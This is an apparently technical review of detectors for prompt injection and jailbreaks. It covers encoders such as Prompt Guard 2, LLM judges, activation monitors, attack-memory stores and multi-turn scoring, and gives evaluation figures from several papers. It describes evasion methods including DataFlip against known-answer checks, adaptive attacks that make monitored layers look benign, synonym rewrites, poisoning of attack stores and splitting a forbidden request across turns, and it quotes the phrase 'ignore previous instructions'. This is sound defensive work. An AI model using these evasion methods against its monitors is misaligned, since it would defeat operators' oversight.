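An encoder is a language model that turns text into numbers rather than writing a continuation. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), computes a list of numbers for each token that reflects its context, and combines these lists into one. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the prompt is an attack. Ji and colleagues do this with DeBERTa, a pretrained encoder that many injection detectors use. Developers fine-tune the whole network on prompts labelled as attack or benign. Shire and Kim, for example, used 27,093 such prompts.

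Encoders accept input only up to a fixed length. Shire and Kim truncated prompts to 512 tokens for DeBERTa and 256 for a smaller model. An operator who screens long web pages must therefore split them into pieces, and each piece is another chance for a false alarm.

Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, is a widely used encoder with versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters. The larger version has 279 million parameters if its vocabulary table is included, but that is still very small for a language model. Prakash and colleagues cite response times of milliseconds for encoders of this type. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of injections against agents, tested the larger version on 8,002 items and obtained an AUC of 0.93, which means that it scored most attacks above most benign items. However, few attacks scored high enough to be flagged at the default threshold, so the classifier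 caught only 13.6% of them. An operator who installs it without adjusting the threshold could get very little protection.

Fine-tuning on the operator's own attacks is the obvious remedy, but it can increase false alarms. When the same study fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2, false alarms on a set of benign Wikipedia texts rose from 0% to 47% as training went on. We would therefore repeat the false-alarm test on ordinary text after every round of training, even if the detection rate looks excellent.

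Developers also cannot reuse one trained model's threshold for another. Shire and Kim trained a DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed. For each version, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on a validation set. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the versions had nearly identical F1 scores on ordinary test data.

Encoders also lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. The smaller model caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code, but nearly all of those in other fields. A simpler classifier, which weighs single words and word pairs, kept its detection rate on legal text but flagged 25% of the benign legal prompts. Neither problem would be visible in a single overall score, and the two need different corrections.

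### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the prompt and a written policy, and it can also receive the application's system prompt, which describes the assistant's purpose. It returns a verdict. The operator can obtain a score by asking for a level of confidence, as GovTech did, or by reading the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe". Each check requires a call to a full language model, so it costs more and takes longer than a check with an encoder.

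In exchange, the operator can change the policy without training anything. Adding a sentence that allows quoting or explaining an attack should let the trainer's request through. The exemption must not depend on quotation marks, because an attacker can put them around a real command. The judge has to decide whether the assistant would obey the quoted text, which is harder than recognising quoted text.

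A judge model can overreact to alarming words in harmless prompts. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check what the main one receives. SelfDefend caught 99% of jailbreaks and flagged only 4% of ordinary benign prompts, but it flagged 55% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Adding such prompts to its benign training data reduced that rate to 26% with no loss of detection. A greater ability to understand language therefore does not ensure that a detector can distinguish a prompt's topic from its intention.

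Known-answer detection tests whether a text diverts a language model from an instruction, rather than asking the model to judge the text. The detector instructs the model to repeat a secret key and then appends the text under examination. If the model doesn't return the key, the text has presumably diverted it. Prakash and colleagues describe an attack called DataFlip that defeats this check by telling the model to return the key if asked for one and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The attack works because the injected text is in the same input as the test instruction and can refer to it. A judge that reads untrusted text is exposed to the same kind of interference.

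### Detectors that read activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. A detector that uses them needs access to the model's internals, so it is available to operators who run their own model but not to those who rent one through an ordinary API. The detector may add little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway.

Zhang and colleagues compared several of these detectors. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations at the end of the prompt match the direction typical of refusals. HSF passes activations from the last layer to a small classifier. SaP marks out a region of safe activations at one layer and flags any prompt whose activations fall outside it.

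The researchers' own detector, MTK, tracks a prompt through all the layers. It keeps 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts for reference. At each layer it ranks them by distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten closest prompts are all benign, and 55.5 if fifty harmful prompts are closer than any benign one. Benign prompts tend to keep a low average across the layers, while jailbreaks move between harmful and benign neighbours. A separate algorithm, trained only on benign prompts, flags unusual sequences of averages.

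All thresholds in the following table were set for a target false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary benign prompts. The last column gives results for jailbreaks that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector optimised against it.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words | Adapted jailbreaks caught (Llama 2 / Vicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSF | 38% | 32% | 28% / 0% |
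| HiddenDetect | 83% | 6% | 4% / 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 3% | 0% / 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 2% | 76% / 85% |

On these figures, activations can distinguish alarming words from harmful intentions better than a judge can. But monitoring them can fail completely against an informed attacker, who only has to make the monitored layer look benign. MTK did much better, but its developers also designed the attack against it. Rankings are hard to attack with the usual gradient methods, so the attack minimised a substitute for MTK's real score, and someone else may find a better substitute. Both models tested are small and date from 2023. The attacker also had access to their weights, which attackers of a hosted service usually lack.

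None of these prompts resembled the trainer's. Their alarming words were about crime and violence, and a detector that handles those words well may still flag a phrase like "ignore previous instructions".

### Trigger words in harmless prompts

Blocking the trainer is an example of over-blocking, or over-defence, in which a detector rejects a harmless prompt because it contains words that are common in attacks. The usual test is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain one, two or three of these trigger words, with 113 prompts for each number.

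Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative version of this test on five classifiers in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They measured how often each classifier rejected ordinary benign prompts, 113 benign prompts with three trigger words, and the same 113 prompts with those words removed.

| Classifier | Ordinary benign prompts | With trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
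|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the trigger words from the same prompts tests their effect better than comparing the first two columns, which describe different prompts. Removal lowers Lakera Guard's rate by only 11 percentage points, whereas the jump between the columns, which Li and colleagues emphasise, reaches 49 points for Lakera Guard. Trigger words explain more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms on this set and nearly all of Prompt Guard 2's, but few of the other classifiers'. Something else about the prompts, perhaps their subject or phrasing, also causes false alarms.

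Prompt Guard 2 does best by a wide margin. This may be partly because it rarely flags anything, as its detection rate at the default threshold was low in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran general safety classifiers on NotInject. Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, and ShieldGemma flagged no prompts. Likewise, these classifiers look for unsafe content in general, so a rate of zero is impressive only if they also catch injections. NotInject cannot test that because it contains no injections.

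Munirathinam's patterns flagged only 3 of NotInject's 339 harmless prompts (0.9%), because the prompts contain single suspicious words and the patterns look for whole phrases. Shire and Kim's benign prompts discuss injections and system prompts, so they are more likely to contain those phrases, as the trainer's request does. Prompts like these are a better test for a system whose users work in security.

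The standard way to reduce false alarms is to train on hard negatives, which are benign examples that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim tried this and checked the results separately by source. False alarms almost disappeared on 600 prompts that they had written themselves under fixed guidelines. On 872 prompts from public collections, the false alarm rate stayed far above the 10% target, however many hard negatives they added. They would not have seen this if they had tested only on their own prompts.

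Raising the threshold did not help enough either. Before the extra training, Shire and Kim tried every threshold for each of their three trained classifiers. At thresholds that kept F1 on ordinary test data at 0.95 or more, every classifier flagged at least 23% of the public benign prompts on average. They suspect that the classifiers have learned the wrong features, which would explain why changing the threshold doesn't fix the problem. They did not test hard negatives drawn from the same kind of public collections, which would be the natural next step for an operator with a supply of real benign traffic.

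The position of text in a prompt can also mislead a model, as its wording can. Li and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to resist injections without a separate detector. When they put two harmless exam questions into one prompt, one such model, a version of Llama 3, refused 6% of the questions in first position and 90% of those in second. In typical training data the attack comes after the legitimate task, and the model had apparently learned to reject whatever comes last.

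### What the parts contribute in combination

Ji and colleagues combined rules with an encoder, DeBERTa, in a single classifier. They computed ten yes-or-no features for each prompt. Eight of these each record whether the prompt contains a word from a list associated with one type of attack. They built the lists from frequent words in their training data and added synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. The other two features record runs of question-and-answer pairs and repeated words. The classifier attaches the ten values to DeBERTa's numerical summary of the prompt, and two further layers use the combined values to compute the probability of an attack.

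This is a less strict use of rules than blocking every prompt that matches. The lists contain "ignore", but also "great", "time" and "play", so they would be useless as a blocklist. As features, the words only shift the probability, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. The trainer's request would activate the feature for "ignore" but would not necessarily be flagged.

The researchers trained the encoder alone, then with the word features, then with all ten features, to find out what each part contributed. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the precision.

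| Test set | Encoder alone | With word features | With all ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard-v2, same source as the training data | 93.3%, 99.6% | 95.6%, 98.8% | 98.6%, 98.0% |
| ivanleomk-v2, external | 91.7%, 97.7% | 92.2%, 98.7% | 93.9%, 98.2% |
| deepset-v2, external | 77.9%, 91.6% | 79.2%, 95.3% | 84.3%, 97.0% |

On the test set from the same source as the training data, the features raised detection but lowered precision. A lower threshold for the encoder alone might have had the same effect. The external sets provide better evidence that the features help, because both detection and precision improved on them. The gain on ivanleomk-v2 is modest, since the percentages correspond to 387 attacks caught with seven false alarms, compared with 378 and nine for the encoder alone. The gain on deepset-v2 is larger but less certain, because the full model's reported accuracy, 91.2%,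 is lower than its precision and detection rate imply. The full model's results on safeguard-v2 have the same discrepancy.

Ji and colleagues also placed the full detector in front of five language models and sent them 251 attacks. On GPT-4o, the detector reduced the number of successful attacks from 73 to 26. The test included no benign prompts, so it does not show how many of them the detector would have blocked.

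Prakash and colleagues, in a paper published in the *Journal of Computing Theories and Applications* in January 2026, apply three layers of checks in sequence. The first uses rules, the second is a semantic layer built mainly on a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa encoder, and the third is a "behavioural" layer. The precision of 1.000 and detection rate of 0.950 that they advertise come from the first two layers alone, which caught 57 of 60 attacks and raised no false alarms on 56 benign prompts. With all three layers, the system caught the same number of attacks but raised one false alarm, which lowered precision to 0.983.

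The rules seem to have added nothing either. After its last round of training, the encoder alone had the same accuracy, precision, detection rate and F1 score as the two-layer system. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that runs on any laptop, caught 56 attacks, one fewer than the two-layer system, and also raised no false alarms. With so few benign prompts in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%, which would mean 5,000 false alarms a day for the hypothetical assistant.

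The framework's "behavioural" layer examines the model's output, not the user's behaviour. It checks whether a response departs from a reference answer, breaks the system prompt's rules or includes an unexpected tool call. It has no record of the user's earlier activity. These checks might be valuable for an agent, but the dataset consists of labelled prompts, so it provides little evidence of whether they work.

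All 116 test prompts came from the same published collection as the 546 training prompts, which matters more to the result than the architecture does. Munirathinam tested pattern detectors on the same 116 prompts without training them on the collection, and they caught one of the 60 attacks. Ji and colleagues' encoder, trained on other data, caught 78% of the attacks in an English-language selection from the collection. A classifier can detect 95% of attacks when it has been trained on others from the same source, but an operator should not expect that rate on attacks from new sources.

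Munirathinam's *Beyond Pattern Matching*, which first appeared in April 2026, borrows seven techniques from other fields and evaluates some of them as additions to patterns. One is sequence alignment, which biologists use to find related stretches of DNA or protein. The detector finds the best match between a prompt and 187 known attack phrases, allowing for substitutions and gaps. An identical word adds 3 to the score, a listed synonym adds 2, and an unrelated or extra word subtracts 1. An exact copy of a four-word attack phrase scores 12, and a version with every word replaced by a listed synonym still scores 8. The detector flags the prompt if the score, adjusted to a common scale, exceeds 0.6.

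In the collection of 116 prompts, alignment raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14, with no false alarms among the 56 benign prompts. On NotInject, however, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. One cause is that the synonym lists treat "show" like "reveal", so a request to show the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can look like an attempt to extract a system prompt. On AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks, alignment caught one more attack and raised three more false alarms.

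Another technique looks for the change of author that an indirect injection causes. The detector divides the text into overlapping windows of 50 tokens and measures nine features of style in each, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters. It flags the document if two neighbouring windows differ too much. It needs at least 100 tokens, so it would not check the trainer's short request.

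On 80 artificial documents that Munirathinam wrote with the detectors in mind, adding the change-of-author check to the patterns raised F1 from 0.889 to 1.000. Adding alignment gave the same improvement, because each technique caught the six attacks that the patterns had missed. Munirathinam then generated 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained injections in the same tone as the surrounding text. The change-of-author check caught none of these injections. A system combining it with patterns and alignment caught 22, and the reported F1 score of 0.815 implies two false alarms among the 20 clean documents. The first test overstated the value of the change-of-author check because its attacks resembled the ones the developer had in mind.

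Attackers who knew how the checks worked evaded them even more easily. Munirathinam rewrote 20 attacks using synonyms missing from the published lists, and the number caught by the alignment check fell from 19 to zero. Keeping attacks under 100 tokens was enough to evade the change-of-author check. The complete system still blocked all 20 of these short attacks, and it blocked 14 without its trained classifier.

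Munirathinam presents this as support for combining different mechanisms. But the trained classifier flagged all 20 short attacks by itself, so the combination did no better than the classifier alone, and nobody had adapted the attacks to that classifier. The main experiments also left the classifier out, so they show what the new techniques add to patterns but not what they add to an encoder, which an operator who already runs one would want to know.

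## Comparing new prompts with a store of past attacks

Munirathinam's alignment check compares a prompt with known attack phrases word by word, so it misses synonyms that are not on its lists. An attack store lets the detector compare new prompts with earlier attacks by meaning. Once someone has confirmed a new attack, the detector can check for it without retraining.

### From text to a similarity score

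The detector compares texts using an embedding model, an encoder that turns a whole text into a single list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train the model to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The operator stores the embedding of each confirmed attack. When a new prompt arrives, the detector computes its embedding with the same model, finds the nearest stored embeddings and converts their similarity to the prompt's embedding into a score.

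The usual measure is cosine similarity. It treats the two lists as arrows and depends only on the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the store holds one attack, an order to ignore all instructions and print the system prompt, with the embedding (3, 4, 0). A paraphrase of it has the embedding (4, 3, 0). The products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The table adds other texts, also with invented embeddings.

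| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the stored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the stored attack | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| Security trainer's request for a slide about such attacks | (2, 2, 1) | 0.93 |
| Request to summarise a school's rules | (1, 2, 2) | 0.73 |
| Hidden line telling assistants to recommend a cookbook | (2, 1, 2) | 0.67 |
| Question about roasting vegetables | (2, −1, 2) | 0.13 |

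A threshold of 0.95 catches the paraphrase without a false alarm. Lowering it to 0.90 wrongly blocks the trainer's prompt and catches no more attacks. Catching the hidden line would require a threshold of 0.65, which would also flag the request about school rules.

False alarms also increase as the store grows, even if the threshold stays the same. If each of 1,000 stored attacks matches one benign request in 100,000, and no request matches two of them, the store flags 1% of benign requests, the same share as the hypothetical assistant's classifier.

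### Why the store needs benign entries

Storing benign texts that resemble attacks can protect people like the trainer. Suppose the operator adds an earlier request, labelled benign, for a quiz question about the same attack phrase, and its embedding is (3, 6, 2). The trainer's request has a similarity of 0.95 to this entry and 0.93 to the attack.

kNNGuard, a detector by Abdelfattah and colleagues, turns such comparisons into a score by letting the nearest entries vote. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, describes the formula. Each neighbour i has a label yᵢ, which is 1 for texts the detector should reject and 0 for those it should allow, and a weight wᵢ = 1 / (1 − similarity). The score is

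s = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_k y_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

kNNGuard stores 50 entries of each kind and uses the 13 nearest. With only the two entries from the example, the weights for the paraphrase are 25 for the attack and 7 for the benign entry, so its score is 25/32, or 0.78.

| Text | Similarity to the attack | Similarity to the benign entry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
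| Trainer's request | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| School rules | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Hidden line | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Roasting vegetables | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

A threshold of 0.5 now separates the paraphrase from the trainer's request, which used to score almost as high as the paraphrase. But the question about vegetables scores higher than the trainer's request, although it resembles neither stored entry. The vote measures only which kind of entry is nearer, not how far away both are. We would therefore store ordinary requests too, and record the distance to the nearest entry alongside the score.

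### Text embeddings and hidden states

An operator with access to a model's internals can compare hidden states, the activations each layer outputs, instead of text embeddings. In its description of kNNGuard, the security company Mindgard argues that a harmless programming question and a malicious request to execute code are hard to separate by text embedding because they may use similar language. The model's hidden states may also reflect what the prompt asks it to do.

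kNNGuard uses both. It takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token at nine evenly spaced layers, computes a neighbour score at each layer, and gives more weight to layers where the two kinds of entry lie far apart relative to the spread within each kind. It computes another score from a text embedding. If one score is more decisive than the other, meaning further from 0.5 by a margin of over 0.1, kNNGuard uses that score alone. Otherwise it blends them.

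Ronchetti tested this on two models with 4 billion parameters each. One task was to recognise harmful content, such as hate speech and threats of violence. This task is related to attack detection, but harmful content is easier to recognise from its topic. The stored entries were at most 256 tokens long. On prompts of that length, the hidden states had an average AUC of 0.74, but on prompts above 1,000 tokens this fell to 0.55, close to guessing. The text embedding alone still reached 0.78 on the long prompts, and combining it with the hidden states lowered the AUC to 0.72.

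This happens because the last token's hidden state changes with the length of the prompt, whatever the prompt contains, so long prompts end up far from all the short entries. When Ronchetti compared long prompts with a separate set of long entries, the AUC rose to 0.72 for the hidden states alone and to 0.89 for the combination. Reading the hidden states every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores raised the AUC for the hidden states alone to 0.83.

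The text embedding may work less well against injections than it did on these prompts. Its model processes only the first 256 tokens, but the harmful subject was recognisable throughout these prompts. If a recipe page exceeded that limit and had a single malicious line at the bottom, the line would be cut off. As with other encoders, the operator has to split long pages, and should compare the pieces with stored entries of similar length.

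The choice of layer matters too. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and benign prompts become reliably separable in a model's early layers. The study covered only manually written jailbreaks and similar prompts, not attacks built by automatic optimisation, which could be much harder to separate.

### The Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard

*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, December 2025) presents the Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard (MAAG). MAAG combines a store of hidden states with two LLM agents that decide what goes into it.

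MAAG first selects the model layer where the hidden states of stored attacks and stored benign prompts have the lowest cosine similarity, averaged over pairs of one attack and one benign prompt. This criterion is weaker than kNNGuard's because it ignores the spread within each group. At a layer where all prompts differ widely, attacks will differ from benign prompts but also from each other.

At the selected layer, MAAG retrieves the stored states most similar to the new prompt's state. It averages the retrieved attack states and benign states separately, then gives the prompt the label of the closer average. As described, this produces a yes-or-no answer with no threshold to adjust, but an operator could obtain a score by subtracting the prompt's similarity to the benign average from its similarity to the attack average.

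The agents, both running on GPT-4o mini in the main tests, then check the label. One drafts a response to the prompt or refuses it. The other receives the prompt, the draft and the label from memory, and judges whether the first agent reacted appropriately. If not, the first agent tries again using that feedback. The final outcome becomes MAAG's verdict.

In the last step, MAAG saves the hidden state and the simulated response with the agents' label. New entries first go into a short-term memory that the search does not use. Only novel attacks and "high-quality" examples move to the long-term memory, where they influence later verdicts.

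The abstract claims an accuracy of 98% and an F1 score of 96%, while the introduction gives an average accuracy of 85%. The main results, for five open models and six kinds of attack, support the lower figure, but it averages accuracy and F1 together. Accuracy alone averages 83%. It reaches 98% only for GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request, and falls to 45% for requests translated into Zulu. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 48% of the Zulu attacks and 61% of all attacks.

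"Accuracy" here also seems to mean the detection rate, because the reported F1 scores are what we would expect from tests that contain only attacks. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 100% on such tests. Leng and colleagues tested benign prompts separately and report few false alarms, but each benign set contained at most 200 prompts. A detector with no false alarms on one of these sets could still wrongly flag about 1.5% of benign prompts.

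They also switched off parts of MAAG on Llama 2, one of the five models. The table shows the share of attacks caught.

| Attack | Memory alone | Agents alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved prompts) | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR (prompts refined by another model) | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| DrAttack (request split and reassembled) | 55% | 75% | 65% |
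| Base64 (encoded request) | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Zulu (translated request) | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Average | 50% | 71% | 70% |

On average, the agents did no better with the memory than without it. The memory helped considerably with PAIR attacks but hurt with Base64 attacks, all of which it missed. The judging agent receives the memory's label, so a wrong "benign" label may have led it to misjudge attacks it would otherwise have caught. Leng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both parts are indispensable. With the stronger GPT-4, the agents alone caught 78%, more than the complete system with GPT-4o mini.

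Memory could still help over time despite these figures. In another experiment, detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when MAAG could update its store and stayed flat when it could not. But the agents make MAAG slow for an operator who wants a fast lookup. One table implies about 3 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.75 for Llama Guard, while the paper's text gives an added delay of around 10 seconds.

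### Learning from a few examples

A store is most useful if a handful of examples is enough to recognise an attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test of this idea in *Rapid Response*. They gave a defence a few successful examples of six jailbreak strategies, then measured how often new attacks still succeeded. Some new attacks used the same strategy on other harmful requests. Others used a variant of the strategy, such as Morse code where the examples had used a Caesar cipher.

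The researchers first multiplied the examples. For each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. They then tried five ways of using the imitations:

- A language model wrote search patterns that matched the attacks.
- A simple classifier learned to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of benign prompts.
- A guard model received the five stored attacks most similar to the new prompt as examples.
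- The researchers fine-tuned the guard model on the attacks and on benign prompts.
- A language model wrote a protective text to append to every user prompt.

Fine-tuning worked best: after one observed example per strategy, it reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of variants by a factor of more than 15. The search patterns also did well on similar attacks, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on variants. Retrieving similar attacks for the guard model held up better on variants. This suggests that a store may be more useful for supplying examples to a guard model than for making the decision on its own.

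Most of the gain from fine-tuning depended on the imitations. Across similar attacks and variants, 12% succeeded without imitations and about 1.3% succeeded with all 1,000 per strategy. An operator can also add imitations of each confirmed attack to a store, though each one could cause more false alarms.

The false-alarm test was comparatively easy. Peng and colleagues used ordinary ChatGPT conversations from which others had already removed inappropriate content, so few of them would resemble the trainer's request. They took the benign training prompts from the same collection, which they acknowledge probably helped the fine-tuned guard. All five methods increased refusals, but fine-tuning increased them the least.

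Later work emphasises retrieval more. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses a database of known attacks to infer the malicious request behind a prompt. It is designed to adapt to new attacks without retraining and to let the operator control the balance between safety and usefulness. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) adds examples of safe behaviour to the model's context and tests whether the four retrieved examples belong to the same type of attack as the new prompt. This is a sensible test for any store, because an embedding may group two phishing requests by subject even if one uses role-play and the other a cipher.

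### Keeping the store accurate

An attack store needs a way to decide which prompts count as attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards by analysing the model's outputs. Rebuff relied on leaked canary tokens. MAAG leaves the decision to its agents, and Leng and colleagues describe no human check. MAAG's judging agent is instructed to prefer refusal when uncertain, so ambiguous benign prompts are likely to enter the store as attacks.

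A wrong label can spread to later requests. If the trainer's request is stored as an attack, the detector will flag the next trainer's request, and an automatic system may store that one as an attack too. Proliferation would add 1,000 imitations of the mistaken entry. We would have a person confirm each attack before it affects other users, and record where each label came from. Reviewers could then find all the entries that depend on a mistake and remove them together.

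Attackers may also create wrong labels deliberately. Suppose an attacker copies a popular template for job applications and adds an obvious injection at the end. A reviewer may well correctly confirm the prompt as an attack. But because most of its text is the template, its embedding may be close to those of honest applicants' prompts, which the detector would then block. Attackers may also try to get attacks saved as benign entries, which would lower the scores of similar attacks later. Peng and colleagues warn in general terms that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may be able to exploit it.

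Storing only the malicious passage makes the template trick harder. The operator can also compare each proposed entry with a sample of recent benign traffic before activating it. An entry that matches hundreds of ordinary requests is either mislabelled or too general. Limiting the number of entries from each account also helps, though an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

Duplicates distort the vote among nearest neighbours. If kNNGuard's store contained seven copies of one attack, they could take seven of the 13 places and outvote six different benign entries at a similar distance. The operator should keep one copy and count how often the attack occurs. Variants with different wording should have their own entries, since they extend the range of prompts that can be recognised.

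An entry's record of false alarms is a better reason to delete it than its age alone, because attackers can easily reuse old attacks. If reviewers have cleared 38 of the last 40 prompts that an entry flagged, it probably needs a stricter threshold, a benign example stored near it, or removal. Entries for attacks that no longer work on the current model can still help identify people who are trying them.

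An operator who changes the embedding model has to recompute every stored embedding, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. Stored hidden states also have to be recomputed when the main model changes. MAAG stores hidden states instead of raw text to make searches faster, but an operator who keeps no copy of the text cannot recompute them. The text consists of users' prompts, so an operator who keeps it also needs rules on access and deletion.

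### Attacks without a neighbour

A store recognises variants of what it contains. The hidden line about the cookbook has a similarity of 0.67 to the stored attack and 0.76 to the benign entry, so the vote treats it as benign. A new kind of attack will usually get past the store until the operator notices it. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response more suitable where a single failure does little damage than where one harmful answer could cause a catastrophe.

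A large distance between a prompt and its nearest entry can at least show that the store holds nothing relevant. A detector could then label the prompt "unknown" and pass it to another check. But honest users also bring up new subjects, and when attacks make up 0.1% of requests, most unfamiliar prompts are likely to be harmless.

*JailDAM* (2025) relies less on captured attacks because it fills its memory with descriptions of forbidden content and updates them during use. It detects jailbreaks of models that process both images and text, and its AUC was on average 0.10 higher than the second-best method tested. The descriptions can match a new attack if its forbidden subject is still recognisable. They help less against prompt injection, because an instruction to recommend a cookbook or send an email involves no forbidden subject.

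## Reading the conversation and the agent's saved memory

An attack store doesn't help when a pupil gets the homework tutor to write a forbidden essay piece by piece, because honest pupils send the same individual requests. The detector has to score the whole conversation. To catch poisoned memory, it also has to examine the agent's saved notes.

### Four ways to score a conversation

Suppose a classifier gives each message a score from 0 to 1, and the operator blocks any message that scores 0.6 or more. The table shows invented scores for five messages from the pupil, in order.

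| Message | Score | Highest so far | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is *Macbeth* about? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Suggest a thesis about ambition for my essay. | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Turn it into an outline with three headings. | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Write a sample paragraph for the first heading. | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| Now do the other two in the same style. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.16 |

Every message passes, yet after the fifth reply the pupil has the essay.

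The simplest score for the conversation is the highest score of any message so far:

Hₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the score of message t. The result is 0.5, so this method misses the pupil, as single checks do. It is also more likely to flag a benign conversation the longer it runs. If each benign message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold, independently of the others, the method flags 0.5% of five-message benign conversations and 4.9% of fifty-message ones.

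A running sum with decay adds up weak evidence and gradually forgets it:

Rₜ = sₜ + λRₜ₋₁

The decay factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the earlier sum is kept. The table uses 0.8, and a threshold of 1.0 would catch the pupil at the fifth message, before the tutor writes the last two paragraphs. But if every message scores s, the sum approaches s / (1 − λ), or 5s here, so a security trainer whose messages all score 0.25 would cross the threshold at the eighth. With λ at 0.5, the trainer's sum could never exceed 0.5 while the pupil's would still reach 0.81, so a threshold of 0.7 would separate them. However, a lower λ makes detection easier to evade. If the pupil asked three unrelated questions between one step and the next, only a sixteenth of the earlier sum would remain.

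The direction of change can be measured as the average rise per message over the last k steps:

Dₜ = (sₜ − sₜ₋ₖ) / k

For the pupil, with k = 4, this is (0.5 − 0.1) / 4 = 0.1. For the trainer, it is zero however long the conversation lasts. But benign conversations also often move from general questions to specific ones, and a longer conversation is more likely to contain a rise by chance. If scores fluctuate at random, any three in a row are in rising order one time in six, so a rule that matches three rising scores in a row would match about three times in a benign conversation of twenty messages.

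An LLM judge that reads the whole transcript needs no formula to combine message scores. It can detect that the requested paragraphs add up to an essay, whatever their individual scores. But if it rereads the transcript after every user message, a conversation with fifty user messages requires 1,275 message readings instead of fifty. Long benign conversations also contain more text it could misinterpret, since a novelist's session, for example, may include dozens of lines that look bad out of context.

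Operators may be tempted to average the scores instead. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves why this fails: if every message scores 0.5, any weighted average is 0.5, whether there is one message or twenty. Corll's alternative for pattern-based detectors is

score = highest score + 0.45 × share of messages that match a pattern + bonuses

The detector adds bonuses for matches in several categories of pattern, for rising scores and for near-repetitions of the same message. It blocks the conversation at 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 give 0.95, while a single match of 0.3 among four messages gives 0.41. Because the score depends on the share of messages that match, occasional matches don't keep adding up in a long benign conversation. But an attacker can also lower the score by sending harmless messages, and some of the attacks that Corll's detector missed had harmless openings.

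The detector caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 benign conversations (1.2%). The detection rate probably overstates how well the detector works, because Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from sentences in published jailbreak prompts, choosing sentences in the categories the detector's patterns cover. The detector caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which use innocuous language. It would also miss the pupil, since none of the pupil's messages contains a suspicious phrase.

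### What earlier turns add

Qiu and Li (2026) tested the same detector with and without the earlier messages in a conversation in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. The detector sorts known harmful and benign texts into groups, averages the embeddings in each group, and checks whether a new text is closer to a harmful or a benign average. They replayed 896 conversations turn by turn and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn triggered the detector. In 568 of the conversations, the user spread an attack based on a word-substitution cipher over several messages. The other 328 were harmless, though about half contained alarming words.

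| Text given to the detector | Attacks missed | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 36 (6.3%) | 168 (51.2%) |
| All user messages so far | 24 (4.2%) | 72 (22.0%) |

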